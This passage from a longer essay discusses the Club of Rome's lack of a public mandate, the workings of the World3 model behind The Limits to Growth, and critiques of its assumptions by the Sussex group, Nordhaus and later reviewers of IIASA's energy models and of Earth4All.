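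The book was a bestseller, but estimates of its sales differ widely. Dartmouth Library gives more than 10 million copies in 28 languages, while *Club of Rome* gives 30 million. Whitehead remembered sales of tens of thousands in America and millions in more crowded countries such as the Netherlands and Japan.

The researchers wanted this attention. Seefried (2011), in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*, writes that they meant to stir up public opinion to prevent the disaster they described. Whitehead called the book a "blunt instrument" and thought only a blunt one would have worked, since more careful studies had gone largely unnoticed. But many readers mistook a conditional scenario for a prophecy, and the Club's members spent much of their 1973 note correcting them.

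The Club of Rome's *The age of stubborn hope* (2026) describes the publicity more flatteringly. It says that Donella Meadows, the lead author of *The Limits to Growth*, and her colleagues presented their ideas in dozens of countries, and that "this global consultation built political legitimacy before the report's release". But presenting a study to people is consultation only if they have some chance to change the result. After a Club seminar in Rio de Janeiro in July 1971, a group of Latin American scientists decided to study the world's problems from the developing countries' point of view, using their own model.

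The Club of Rome's executive committee had its own reservations and put some of them in a commentary at the end of the book. There it reported objections from people who had seen early versions that the model had few variables, treated the whole world as one unit and gave too little weight to new technology. The committee also denied that the project was "a piece of futurology" and called it an analysis of current trends and their possible outcomes. A year later the members wrote that the model could not yet provide a sure basis for policy changes.

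The committee was far less cautious about what should be done. *The Club of Rome on "The Limits to Growth"* (1972) quotes it as having "no doubt" that a new course would require international measures and joint planning "on a scale and scope without precedent". It expected radical reform of political institutions up to the level of "world polity", and wanted rich countries to organise a fairer distribution of the world's wealth. If the model was too weak to guide policy, it was also too weak to support this programme, so the committee must have relied largely on what its members already believed.

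### The charge of self-appointment

Critics who say that the Club appointed itself are making an argument with several steps:

1. The Club's leaders told the whole world to change its values, goals and institutions.
2. People who tell the whole world how to change need its authorisation, or must at least answer to it.
3. Nobody outside the Club chose its members, and nobody outside could remove them.
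4. The Club's leaders therefore had no right to act as they did.

To reject the claim that they had told the world what to do, the Club's members stressed that *The Limits to Growth* was a report to them, not by them. But their executive committee signed the commentary on the report, in which it asked for a great deal.

A better defence is that nobody needs authorisation to give a warning. Readers of *The Limits to Growth* could judge the argument and reject it, as many economists did. A rule that only people with a mandate could write about the world's future would have silenced Harrison Brown and most of the Club's critics.

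This defence works well for the book, but less well for what the Club's members did in private. A few of them held closed meetings with heads of state and government at Salzburg in 1974, Guanajuato in 1975 and near Stockholm in 1978. The participants agreed to publish no record, but Whitehead kept notes at the Stockholm meeting, where armed men with dogs patrolled the grounds. One speaker wanted to make the public accept sacrifices both by building a new ethic and by trying "to frighten people". Another asked whether leaders would first have to block the democratic process. The reply, according to the notes, was that they must not depart from democracy and should convince the public instead.

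The notes contain no evidence of a plot, and the speakers were probably more candid because the meeting was private. But the people who would have had to make the sacrifices could not hear the discussion or reply to it. According to the Club's 2026 history, Anitra Thorhaug, a long-standing member, said the intention was "whispering into the ears of those in power". The argument that persuasion needs no mandate depends on the audience being free to disagree. The heads of state could disagree, but the citizens their decisions would bind were not there to do so.

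Companies, trade unions and churches also talk to ministers in private, and a defender could cite this in the Club's favour, but ministers know whose interests these groups represent and can allow for them. The Club's members said that they took no sectional view and were concerned with "the human condition in the total sense". That claim makes their advice harder to discount, so the Club should have been more open than these groups, but its closed meetings made it less open.

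### When advice becomes agenda-setting

Advisers set the agenda when they decide which problems officials discuss or which solutions they consider. Every successful warning does this to some extent, because it gets people to discuss a neglected subject, as a newspaper does when it exposes a scandal. Agenda-setting becomes a problem of mandate when officials depend on one group for their options and outsiders cannot see what that group has left out.

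The Club's members came closer to this with a second computer model, which Pestel built with Mihajlo Mesarovic, a systems engineer in Cleveland. They hoped that analysts would use it to give policy-makers "sets of options" and test the consequences. Time's *Club of Rome Revisited* reported that West Germany was already using the model to study how it could move some industry to poorer countries without harming its own economy. Although a minister could reject any option the model produced, he could not easily notice options that its builders had made impossible to test.

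The Club influenced agendas but did not control decisions. Whitehead's notes describe leaders who understood the problems but believed they would lose their posts if they took the necessary measures. These leaders also expected their successors to know and care less about the problems. The Club's members had sought access to leaders because electoral terms were short, and although access got them a hearing, it did not solve that problem.

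### The Club after Peccei

Peccei's informal way of working depended on his own time, money and charm. After he died in 1984, the members elected King as president, appointed a secretary-general and set up a permanent office in Paris, though not all of them approved. Peccei had argued that a body without employees would never need to keep going just to protect their jobs, and the Club gave up that safeguard in order to survive. In 1991 King and the secretary-general, Bertrand Schneider, published *The First Global Revolution*, the first report by the Club rather than to it. The members had answered a questionnaire and the Club's council had debated the issues before the two men wrote it, so the members contributed more to it than to the 1972 commentary.

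Money remained a problem. Anders Wijkman, who became co-president in 2012, found the Club "in a bit of a crisis". At one point its secretary-general worked without a salary, and a Chinese entrepreneur's gift kept the Club going for a time. The founders had wanted to avoid this kind of dependence on a donor.

The membership changed more slowly. Only two women belonged to the Club in Peccei's lifetime, and Donella Meadows never became a member, although she did more than almost anyone to make it famous. Prince Hassan of Jordan became president in 2001, and Ashok Khosla of India became co-president in 2007. In 2018 the general assembly elected Sandrine Dixson-Declève, from Europe, and Mamphela Ramphele, from South Africa, the first women to lead the Club together. The Club now has more than 150 active members and 35 national associations. Its full members elect the executive committee.

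Mbewe and his co-authors, all communications fellows of the Club, tell much of this in the 2026 history. They are frank about the Club's financial troubles and its early domination by white European men, and they conclude that it has turned from "an elite advisory circle" into a "planetary community". The changes have improved the Club's procedure by making it more inclusive and its leaders more answerable to its members, but they have not given it a mandate from anyone else. Ramphele brought an African voice to the leadership, but Africans outside the Club had no vote in her election and could not remove her.

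## How the World3 model works

The Club of Rome had no public mandate, so the case for heeding its 1972 warning depended largely on World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*. The MIT team used it to simulate the years 1900 to 2100. Some of its results would follow from almost any model of this kind, while others depended on numbers the team had to guess.

### From factories to the whole world

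Forrester had built the largest digital computer of its time before he moved to MIT's management school in 1956 and began to study companies as systems. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, describes an early example in which Forrester attributed waves of hiring and layoffs at some firms to managers responding too late, or too strongly, to changes in sales. Forrester called his method system dynamics and next applied it to cities.

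Forrester sketched a model of the world on the flight home from the Club's meeting in 1970, and published an expanded version, World2, in *World Dynamics* (1971). *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976), by the economist Walter Hecox, lists its five main quantities: population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. Forrester based some of the equations on data and others on intuition, then checked that the model roughly followed history from 1900 to 1970.

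Dennis Meadows's team of seventeen started from World2 and divided it into more detailed parts. By the summer of 1971, according to a press report that Hecox quotes, none of their changes had greatly changed the forecast of crisis. Two models with the same basic design would probably agree even if the design was wrong, so this agreement does not establish that the forecast was robust.

### Stocks, flows and loops

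A stock is an amount that exists at a given moment, such as the number of people or factories. A flow adds to a stock or takes away from it over time. Every stock in World3 has an equation of the same form:

new stock = old stock + length of period × (inflow − outflow)

Industrial capital, meaning factories and machines, is a good example. In the version of World3 distributed by the software company Wolfram, $3 of capital produces $1 of goods a year, capital lasts 14 years on average, and people consume 43% of the output. The rest goes to farming, services and new industrial capital. Suppose that new industrial capital gets 30% of output, and that the world starts with $840 billion of it. In the first year industry produces $280 billion of goods, of which $84 billion is new capital, while $60 billion of old capital wears out. The stock then changes as follows, in billions of dollars:

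- Year 1: 840 + 84 − 60 = 864
- Year 2: 864 + 86.4 − 61.7 = 888.7
- Year 3: 888.7 + 88.9 − 63.5 = 914.1

The capital stock grows by 24, then 24.7, then 25.4, because more capital produces more output, and part of that output becomes new capital. This reinforcing loop, which the MIT team called a positive feedback loop, produces exponential growth, meaning growth by a constant percentage. Wear counteracts this growth through a balancing loop, because a larger stock loses more each year. Capital grows only while investment exceeds wear, just as population grows only while births exceed deaths.

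Delays make balancing loops less effective. *The Limits to Growth* describes a simulation in which farmers began to reduce their use of the insecticide DDT in 1970 and stopped in 2000. The amount of DDT in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. If people act only once they notice the harm, it will therefore keep growing for a while before it declines. A population with many young people also keeps growing for decades after couples start having only two children, because the young have yet to become parents.

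The last component is the lookup table. The team often knew roughly how one quantity affected another but had no formula, so they drew a curve and stored several points from it. The computer estimates the values in between. One table converts the level of pollution into a multiplier on life expectancy. If life expectancy would be 60 years under other conditions and the multiplier is 0.9, it becomes 54. The team had very little evidence for this curve, so they guessed that ten times the current pollution would hardly shorten lives and that a hundred times would shorten them greatly. They tried other curves and kept this one because the choice made little difference to the overall pattern.

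### The five sectors

World3 has five main sectors:

- **Population.** The model has four age groups. In the equations listed by WorldDynamics, a software version of World3, one-fifteenth of the surviving children under 15 move into the next group each year. Food, health services, crowding and pollution affect how long people live. As industry grows, people want fewer children, but only after a long delay.
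- **Food.** Harvests depend on the area of farmland, its fertility, and capital such as tractors and fertiliser. Cities and erosion take land out of use.
- **Industrial capital.** Factories produce consumer goods, farm equipment, buildings for services such as schools and hospitals, and more factories.
- **Non-renewable resources.** A single stock represents every metal and fuel. It has an outflow but no inflow, so it can only fall. As people become richer they use more of it, until their use levels off at about the American rate, seven times the world average in 1970.
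- **Pollution.** A single stock represents long-lasting pollutants such as lead, mercury and some pesticides. Industry and farming add to it, and natural processes remove it slowly. It shortens lives and reduces harvests.

The model treats the world as one unit, without countries or trade, so a famine in one region cannot occur while another has plenty.

Hayes translated the program line by line to understand it. He counted about 150 equations, only 12 of them for stocks and 21 for flows. Most of the complexity is in the others, which carry information from one part of the model to another. The program also contains more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, which the team had to take from evidence or estimate.

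The World3 team also had to choose how to combine effects. The model multiplies the effects of food, health services, crowding and pollution on life expectancy, and keeps the result between 20 and 80 years. If health services disappeared, multiplication could push life expectancy down to the minimum however well people ate. If the team had added the effects instead, the other three would still count. Hayes does not claim that either rule is right, but he wrote that studying the program had not increased his confidence in its predictions.

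### Why the standard run ends in collapse

For the standard run, the team assumed no great change in human values or in how the world economy had worked since 1900. They also assumed that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use. In the run, population and industry grow, and then resources become scarce. Mining companies have to dig deeper and process poorer ores, which takes more capital for each ton. Capital used for mining cannot make other goods, so industrial output and investment fall.

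The capital example shows when growth turns into decline. Capital is again $840 billion, 30% of output is invested, and $60 billion of capital wears out each year. Only the share of capital needed to obtain resources changes.

| Share of capital used to obtain resources | Output ($ billion) | Investment ($ billion) | Change in capital ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 266 | 79.8 | +19.8 |
| 20% | 224 | 67.2 | +7.2 |
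| 40% | 168 | 50.4 | −9.6 |
| 60% | 112 | 33.6 | −26.4 |

Capital begins to shrink when the share passes about 29%, although some of the resource is still in the ground. Industry then cannot supply enough of the fertiliser, pesticides and energy that farms have come to depend on, so food production falls too. Population responds with a delay, so it keeps rising for a time, then falls when the lack of food and health services raises the death rate. In this pattern, called overshoot and collapse, growth passes what resources can sustain and then reverses without anyone controlling it.

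The team reported that the run generally agreed with history from 1900 to 1970. But about 95% of the resource was still left in 1970, so extraction had not yet become a serious burden. This agreement is therefore little evidence that the model was right about what happens when resources run short.

The lookup table for extraction is much more important. Wolfram gives another version for a later scenario with more resources and better technology. In that version, extraction needs only 5% of capital until a fifth of the resource is left, and 10% when a tenth is left. With this table, capital in the example would grow until only about 8% of the resource remained. The new table delays the fall without preventing it, which supports the team's view that the loops matter more than the exact numbers. To prevent the fall, industry would have to keep reducing the resources it uses per unit of output,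 fast enough to offset growth.

### How growth shortens the life of a reserve

*The Limits to Growth* also has a simpler calculation about resources, which needs no computer model. Suppose known reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r* each year. After *t* years, annual use is e^(*rt*) times what it is now. Adding up the use in every year until time *T* gives (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* years' worth of current use. The reserves run out when this equals *s*, so:

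*T* = ln(*rs* + 1)/*r*

For chromium, the known reserves were 775 million tons and miners extracted 1.85 million tons a year, so *s* was about 420 years. Use was growing by 2.6% a year, so *r* was 0.026. This makes *rs* + 1 equal to 11.92. Its natural logarithm is about 2.48, and dividing that by 0.026 gives about 95 years. With five times the reserves, *rs* + 1 is 55.6 and the chromium lasts about 154 years, only 59 years longer.

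The arithmetic is correct, and it shows that dividing reserves by current use can be very misleading when use is growing. But it assumes that use keeps growing at the same rate until the chromium runs out. By year 95, the world would be using about 12 times as much chromium each year as in 1970, and by year 154 about 56 times as much. Long before then, rising prices would probably lead people to use less, recycle more or switch to other metals. Companies would also look for new deposits, and known reserves are not all the chromium that exists.

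The team itself made some of these points. They built a more detailed model of a resource like chromium, with prices, substitutes and improvements in mining. In that model, use of the resource rises and then falls, and mining practically ends after 125 years. Doubling the reserves adds only 20 years.

The book's table of reserves included much shorter times, such as 20 years for petroleum and 9 for gold. These were results of the formula, though a reader could easily mistake them for forecasts. The standard run used a larger, 250-year supply for all resources together. The formula still helps explain the effect of doubling that supply. If use grew by 4% a year, a 250-year supply would last 60 years and a 500-year supply would last 76.

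### What stops growth in the other runs

The team then changed the assumptions to see whether the modeled world could avoid collapse. The changes begin in 1975 unless the table gives another date. "Recycling" means each unit of industrial output needs only a quarter as much newly mined material, and "pollution control" means each unit causes only a quarter as much pollution.

| Assumptions | What happens |
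|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion ends growth |
| Doubled resources | Pollution ends growth, and food runs short |
| Doubled resources and recycling | Pollution ends growth |
| Doubled resources, recycling and pollution control | Food shortage ends growth when farmland runs out |
| Doubled resources, recycling, pollution control and doubled crop yields | Pollution ends growth |
| Doubled resources, recycling, pollution control and perfect birth control | Food shortage ends growth, about 20 years later than without birth control |
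| All the technical measures above | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution end growth together, before 2100 |
| Constant population, with no technical measures | Industry grows rapidly until resources run short |
| Constant population, and constant industrial capital from 1985 | No sudden collapse, but resource shortages eventually reduce output |
| Constant population, constant industrial capital from 1990, and several technical and social changes | A stable world, with resources declining very slowly |

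Technology fails in these runs because each improvement happens once, while growth continues. Industrial output was growing by about 7% a year in the 1960s, fast enough to double in ten years. If each factory's pollution is cut to a quarter but the number of factories quadruples over the next twenty years, total pollution returns to its original level. Critics at the University of Sussex later attacked this treatment of technology.

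Stopping growth did not stabilize the model by itself, so for the stable run the team also assumed recycling, pollution control, more durable machines, better care of the soil, and a preference for services over manufactured goods. Average income in that run reaches about $1,800 a year, three times the world average at the time and about half the American average. Food per person is more than twice its 1970 level, and life expectancy is nearly 70 years.

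To keep population constant, the team set births equal to deaths from 1975, which no government could do, and called this an experimental device. In a less extreme run, couples want two children and have perfect birth control. Population grows much larger before it levels off, so each person has less, though still more than the average in 1970. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, people in the model used about as much of the resource in those 25 years as they otherwise would have used in 125.

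### What the MIT team claimed

The team compared the model to the study of a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can say that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but finding out exactly where it will land takes much more information. They likewise wanted to know the world's "behavior mode", meaning whether population and industry would keep growing, level off, oscillate or collapse. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and made the dates deliberately vague, writing that the exact timing was "not meaningful" and that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction".

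Other passages are worded much more confidently. If existing trends continued, "the most probable result" would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. Without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The team described the world system's basic behaviour as "exponential growth of population and capital, followed by collapse", and did not expect further revisions to change their broad conclusions substantially.

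The Club's defence that the study was conditional on present policies resolves only part of the conflict. The team wrote that each run was valid only until growth ended and collapse began, because people in a crisis would change their behaviour in ways the model did not include. By that standard, World3 could support a claim that growth would go too far, but not a claim about how sudden or uncontrollable the decline would be. The team also calculated no probability to support the phrase "most probable", and Hayes points out that they did not statistically analyse the errors in their inputs.

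The team proposed a "global equilibrium", a state in which population and capital stay roughly constant. Births would equal deaths, investment would equal depreciation, and all four would be as low as possible. Each society could choose its own balance between population size and standard of living. Education, art, research and other activities that use few materials could continue to grow. The team admitted it could say very little about the practical steps towards this state, but wrote that "the general direction for action is obvious".

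*The Limits to Growth* also argued that a written model is better than the unwritten assumptions in a politician's head, because anyone can inspect and criticise it. In 1972, readers could only partly do this with World3. According to Ben Purvis, who studies the model and its reception, the book explained three of the hundred or so causal links in detail and left the full equations to a technical report that came out two years later. Until then, most readers had to accept or reject the conclusions without being able to run the model.

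## The objection that models contain value judgments: the Sussex critique

A few outsiders saw the details of World3 before the technical report came out. In July 1972 the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex invited Donella and Dennis Meadows to visit, and they gave the researchers there technical papers on the model. MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, writes that Dennis Meadows left with the impression that the Sussex researchers broadly agreed with him. The Sussex researchers had concluded that the MIT team would prefer "frank and professional criticism to flattery", and within a year they published fourteen chapters criticizing the work.

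Thirteen researchers wrote *Thinking about the Future* (1973). The economist Christopher Freeman introduced it, and the psychologist Marie Jahoda chaired the project. The overseas edition, *Models of Doom*, also contains a 24-page reply by the MIT team. Hayes calls the book the most carefully argued rebuttal of *The Limits to Growth*.

The Sussex group agreed that population and industry could not grow exponentially for ever on a finite planet. Julien and Freeman (1974), in *Malthus in, Malthus out?*, explain that they objected to using such a limited study to justify a drastic redirection of public and private money. Jahoda feared that the forecast of doom would paralyse officials who had urgent problems to solve, but also that her own group's criticism would encourage people to relax.

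### From assumptions to authority

The Sussex critics argued that modellers can only write down relationships they already believe in, so a model cannot be better than its builders' picture of the world. Anything they leave out has no effect on the result, so leaving something out is as much a choice as including it. The computer then works out the consequences without error, and readers who trust the arithmetic may come to trust the assumptions too. Freeman wrote that the "apparent detached neutrality of a computer model is as illusory as it is persuasive".

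"Malthus in, Malthus out" was a play on the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Thomas Malthus had argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. In the Sussex view, the MIT team had put his belief into the computer and got it back as a finding. But the critics could identify the assumptions they disliked only because the team had written them down, which was the advantage the team claimed for a formal model.

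Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross (1972), who reviewed *The Limits to Growth* for the *New York Times*, objected that World3 had no prices to discourage the use of scarce materials. The MIT team answered that World3 did not need prices because it modeled people's response to scarcity directly. Julien and Freeman replied that price movements often exaggerate changes in supply, so people may react more strongly than the model allowed. The omission matters for the speed of the response, but prices alone do not guarantee an escape from scarcity, since mining still came to an end in the team's own chromium model, which included them.

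The model also left out politics, and Jahoda objected that it lacked the "purposeful adaptive processes" through which people change laws, habits and technologies when they run into trouble. Her colleagues disagreed about whether this was a fault. Craig Sinclair accused the MIT team of rejecting the possibility that better social control could reduce the risk of disaster. Harvey Simmons thought the team was stressing the need for political solutions, and William Page read the runs as showing what would happen if nobody acted. Page's reading fits the book best, since the team left political change out of the equations to recommend it to readers. But the omission makes the standard run a poor guide to what people would actually do.

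### How much depends on the constants

In the Sussex tests, changes to industrial capital and natural resources affected the results far more than changes elsewhere in the model. Julien and Freeman therefore concentrated on capital, where they found that the model used fixed numbers for quantities that vary. The modellers had taken the ratio of $3 of capital to $1 of yearly output from an American study, though the economist Simon Kuznets had found ratios between 2 and 8 within the most industrialised countries. They used 1968 figures to set consumption at 43% of output and to divide investment between industry, services and farming. That division followed a pattern across 58 non-communist countries.

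The team defended its 14-year average life for industrial capital by pointing to the model's output. A 21-year life produced a collapse in 1970, which had not happened, so the team concluded that 14 years was probably about right. In the earlier example of $840 billion of capital, raising the average life from 14 to 21 years cuts yearly wear from $60 billion to $40 billion and increases the capital stock's growth from 2.9% to 5.2% a year. Modellers often adjust a constant until the results fit history, but they cannot then use the fit as independent evidence for the model.

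Donella Meadows accepted part of this criticism. In a statement reproduced in an old Wikipedia article, she called some of the numbers "pure guesses" that were perhaps only of the right order of magnitude. She listed the constant ratio of capital to output among the assumptions she found most dubious.

The Foresight Institute's *Acolytes of neo-Malthusian apocalypticism* makes the more striking claim that a 10% change in only three parameters prevents the collapse. The capital example shows one way this could happen. Suppose that it takes $3.30 of capital to produce $1 of output, that capital lasts 12.6 years, and that people consume 47.3% of output, which reduces the share left for new industrial capital from 30% to 25.7%. Investment is then about $65 billion a year, while about $67 billion of capital wears out, so capital shrinks slightly from the start and the collapse disappears because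 there is no growth to cause it. This sensitivity is a serious objection to any dates or quantities taken from World3, but it does not refute the claim that growth leads to overshoot.

### Technology as a percentage

Freeman wrote that "technical changes are at the heart of our differences". The Sussex group re-ran the model with small annual improvements in resources, recycling and pollution control instead of the MIT team's one-off improvements. According to Freeman, adding technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes".

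The formula for the life of a reserve shows how this works. Suppose the world has a 250-year supply of a resource at the current rate of use, and output grows by 4% a year. How long the supply lasts depends on how fast people reduce the amount of the resource used per unit of output.

| Reduction in resource use per unit of output | How long the supply lasts |
|---|---|
| None | 60 years |
| A single cut to one-quarter | 93 years |
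| 2% every year | 90 years |
| 4% every year | 250 years |
| 5% every year | For ever |

In the last row, total use falls by 1% a year. All future use adds up to 100 years' worth at today's rate, so the supply never runs out. This result depends on whether technology can indefinitely improve faster than output grows. After a century of 5% annual improvements, each unit of output would need less than 1% of the material it needs now. This may be possible for some uses of metal or fuel, but it is hard to imagine for food.

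The MIT team made much the same point in its reply, writing that exponential growth naturally becomes possible once somebody adds "exponential technologies" to the model. The team regarded technology as "socially determined, discontinuous, infinitely varied, and delayed", and accused the Sussex group of treating it as free of cost and wholly beneficial. It also denied having left technology out. Its surviving members later explained that World3 already contained health care, birth control, better farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources. Users could switch on other technologies, such as recycling, from a date they chose.

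Passell, Roberts and Ross thought the team had decided the outcome in advance by letting needs grow exponentially while fixing limits on the improvements that might meet them. This is a fair criticism of the claim that technology could not prevent collapse. But the Sussex runs had the same weakness, because the assumed rate of progress largely determined the result. Neither set of runs could show how fast technology would improve.

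### Nordhaus and Forrester

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's earlier model, World2, in "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data" (1973). He complained that Forrester had not estimated his equations from statistics, and he compared some of them with figures from real countries. He took World2 to imply that population grows faster as people become richer, whereas richer countries generally have slower population growth. Nordhaus wrote that without an accurate model, the main result was "a spurious and misleading precision".

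Forrester and two colleagues replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had tested single relationships, though in the model several act at once. The death rate in World2 is an example:

death rate = normal rate × material multiplier × food multiplier × pollution multiplier × crowding multiplier

If higher living standards lower the material multiplier to 0.8 while industrial pollution raises the pollution multiplier to 1.25, their product is 1 and the death rate stays the same. An economist who compared only income and deaths would wrongly conclude that income has no effect in the model.

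Forrester was right that a fair test has to consider the multipliers together. But testing them together makes the shortage of data more serious, because a modeller with four curves and few statistics to tell their effects apart can redraw the curves to match many different histories. How much this matters depends on how the model is used. Guesses can be enough to start a debate, but a government that means to stop economic growth needs better evidence. *The World Model Controversy* (2005), a working paper, describes Forrester's main purpose as an open debate about the planet's long-term future.

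Economists have their own starting assumptions. An article on the website Resilience complains that their training leads them to expect smooth, gradual change, while real systems can crash. Nordhaus kept his doubts, and in *Lethal Model 2* (1992) he described the anti-growth school as the latest peak in a long cycle of pessimism that began with Malthus.

### Where values enter a model

A modelling choice involves a value judgment when the evidence allows several options and the modeller's view of what matters helps decide between them. Some of the Sussex complaints are instead about questions of fact, such as the average life of a machine, which better statistics could settle.

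Choosing a model's variables involves a judgment about what matters. World3 calculates average income and food per person but not how they are distributed, so a run in which everyone eats modestly can look the same as one in which some people feast and others starve. This may be acceptable to someone concerned only with whether the whole world economy will collapse, but not to someone mainly concerned with poverty. Researchers in Argentina later built their model around meeting basic needs and stated that goal openly.

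Modellers make a similar choice when they decide what to add together. If they combine all pollution into a single total, worldwide restraint looks like the natural remedy, rather than the local remedies that separate local figures would suggest. In a passage that Hecox quotes, Pauline Marstrand and Sinclair objected that World3's single stock of pollution drew attention away from urgent and soluble problems to "an imaginary race against time". Their objection is strong for smoke or sewage, which people can clean up locally, but weak for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the atmosphere wherever it comes from.

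A model's default assumptions describe what happens if nobody intervenes. The MIT team said its standard run continued present trends. Keith Pavitt, another Sussex author, argued that the crisis in that run would not occur if historical trends continued, because he counted technical and political change among those trends. Both sides could claim to extend the past, but they disagreed about which parts of it would continue without deliberate effort. The choice of default also determines who has to prove their case, since readers tend to treat the first run as normal and the others as exceptions.

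Modellers also have to decide how much evidence is enough. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments in this decision, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer needs stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and applied it to decisions within a study, such as how to classify an ambiguous tissue sample from an animal exposed to a toxic chemical.

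A simple calculation makes the point exact. Let *C* be the cost of acting on a false warning and *L* the loss from ignoring a true one. Acting has the lower expected cost if the probability that the warning is true is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *L*)

A warning is worth acting on if it has more than a 10% chance of being true, when ignoring a true warning would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, but the chance has to be above 90% when the harms are reversed. The MIT team believed that overshoot would be terrible and that delay would make it harder to prevent, so it wrote that decisions "cannot wait for perfect models and total understanding". The Sussex group worried more about the harm of stopping growth for a false alarm, especially in countries that still needed more industry. The two groups could therefore agree on how weak the evidence was and still give opposite advice.

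The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need only report probabilities and can leave others to weigh the consequences. This would be a good rule for futures projects if they could follow it. But the MIT team gave no probability for its "most probable result", so a minister could not weigh the consequences himself.

### Was the Sussex group's optimism a value judgment?

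The Sussex researchers asked for much stronger evidence of harm than of future inventions. Sam Cole and Ray Curnow called the model's links between pollution, farming and industry "arbitrary" because there was no firm evidence for them. Sinclair thought scientists often knew too little about pollutants' effects to make firm recommendations about safe levels. Yet the group found it "not unreasonable" to expect a breakthrough within 30 years that would make fusion power cheap and virtually inexhaustible. If fusion came later, they thought, the world could use Canadian oil sands, Venezuelan heavy oil and fuels made from coal. MacNeil points out that fifty years later, fusion was still not workable, and extracting unconventional oil had done great environmental damage.

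The Sussex team admitted that some of their changes to the model "could be criticised as being over-optimistic", but thought them justified as a corrective to the MIT team's pessimism. An exaggerated assumption can show how easily a result changes, as long as nobody treats the new result as the better forecast. But Jahoda also claimed that human inventiveness in changing social arrangements was "without limits even if not without hazards", which no re-run of World3 could support.

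Hecox found that critics who relied on people to adapt did not explain how people would notice the danger in time, given the delays central to the MIT team's argument.

Relying on an optimistic guess about the speed of technical progress instead of taking precautions is a value judgment, even though the guess itself concerns a question of fact. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence people ask for, but not to replace evidence. By her standard, the Sussex group could demand a great deal of evidence before recommending an end to growth, but could not treat the hope of a fusion reactor as a reason to think that energy would be plentiful.

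MacNeil calls the Sussex attitude "toxic positivity", a habit of optimism that makes people who raise problems seem unreasonable. He thinks it spread from this dispute into innovation studies, a field that Freeman and his colleagues helped found. MacNeil is open about his own ecological values and his wish for an economy beyond growth. His quotations show that the Sussex group was too hopeful about particular technologies, but the long-term influence he describes is harder to prove, since many people outside Sussex also believed in technical progress.

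### The energy models at IIASA

The problem arose again in a large study by the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Its energy group published *Energy in a Finite World* in 1981 and took what it called robust conclusions to policy-makers around the world. The group aimed to separate technical questions from political ones and to identify "the facts and conditions for any energy policy".

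IIASA brought in a researcher named Bill Keepin to simplify the models. He found that he could almost do without them, because their outputs were identical to numbers the analysts had chosen by judgment and entered. He also found that tiny changes in the assumptions drastically changed the mix of fuels. To see how a model can have both faults, suppose a program always selects the cheapest fuel, with nuclear power at $100 a unit and coal at $101. It will select nuclear power for everything, but if the nuclear price rises by 2%, it will select coal for everything. If the analyst prevents this by limiting nuclear power to 40% of supply, the program's results will show nuclear power providing 40%.

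According to Brian Wynne's *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies* (1983), people in the field treated Keepin as a bright but naive young idealist who had discovered what everyone already knew, that such models did very little. Wynne found that this view flatly contradicted both what the energy group had published about its models and what outside experts believed about them. If the models were trivial, the group should not have used them to support its claim to objectivity.

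Wynne objected that the group's preferences had passed through the whole analysis almost uncorrected, and that claims of objective control had then hidden them. He did not think these preferences were less legitimate than anybody else's. In his view, the study suited a centralised energy policy with large investments and heavy reliance on technology. This was more than individual analysts' prejudice, because a group that shares an idea of how governments plan may mistake it for a fact.

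Wynne also explained why nobody had stopped this earlier. Physicists usually belong to a community that knows informally how far to trust a particular method and can restrain exaggerated claims. Analysts who combined energy, economics and policy in one huge study had no such community. Wynne supported Keepin and was not a neutral judge, but he added that the study contained valuable work apart from the models. IIASA, to its credit, published both men's criticisms as working papers.

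### The review of Earth4All

Four researchers made similar accusations against a recent Club of Rome project. Its model, Earth4All, is connected with the book *Earth for All*, which recommends five "turnarounds" on poverty, inequality, the empowerment of women, food and energy. In January 2024 Kristín Vala Ragnarsdóttir, an earth scientist and full member of the Club, sent its co-presidents a preliminary review. She wrote it with Harald Sverdrup and Birgit Kopainsky, both professors of system dynamics, and Hördur Haraldsson, an analyst at the European Environment Agency who gave his personal opinion. The revised version from March, *Earth4All system dynamics model (E4A) and Earth for All book (EarthforAll)* (Ragnarsdóttir, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2024), is on the project's own website.

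The reviewers' main charge is that the modellers fixed most of the results in advance. They describe variables that follow a smooth curve from a value for 1980 to one the modellers chose for 2100, which they paraphrase as "it has that value of X because I say so!" If the review is right, the desired future was often an input to Earth4All, whereas the World3 team chose the relationships and then had to run the program to see where they led.

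They also criticise what the modellers left out. Earth4All has no stocks of metals, fossil fuels or other natural resources, so a shortage of materials can never slow the building of wind and solar power. The book calls for empowering women, but the model does not represent women separately in work or income, and it makes gender equality rise with economic output. In the model, nobody dies before the age of 60, and after 2040 there are more people in work than of working age.

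The reviewers ran the model to 2200 and found that the population became negative in some age groups and then died out. The modellers had built it for the years up to 2100, so this result counts against it less than the error in the number of workers, which falls within that period. The reviewers, however, call the 2100 limit "a very poor excuse". The reviewers also judged the model partly by standards from Sverdrup's own publications, and they suggested nine other people who could examine it.

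In *Computational Modelling and Sustainable Development*, Dawes (2023) had set out possible ways to develop Earth4All further, but the reviewers thought the model was probably beyond repair. They told the Club to take the model off its websites, withdraw the papers based on it and start again. They were worried about reputation, because journalists or officials might find the same flaws, and about policy, because the Club was already using the model to support its advice to the United Nations and the European Commission.

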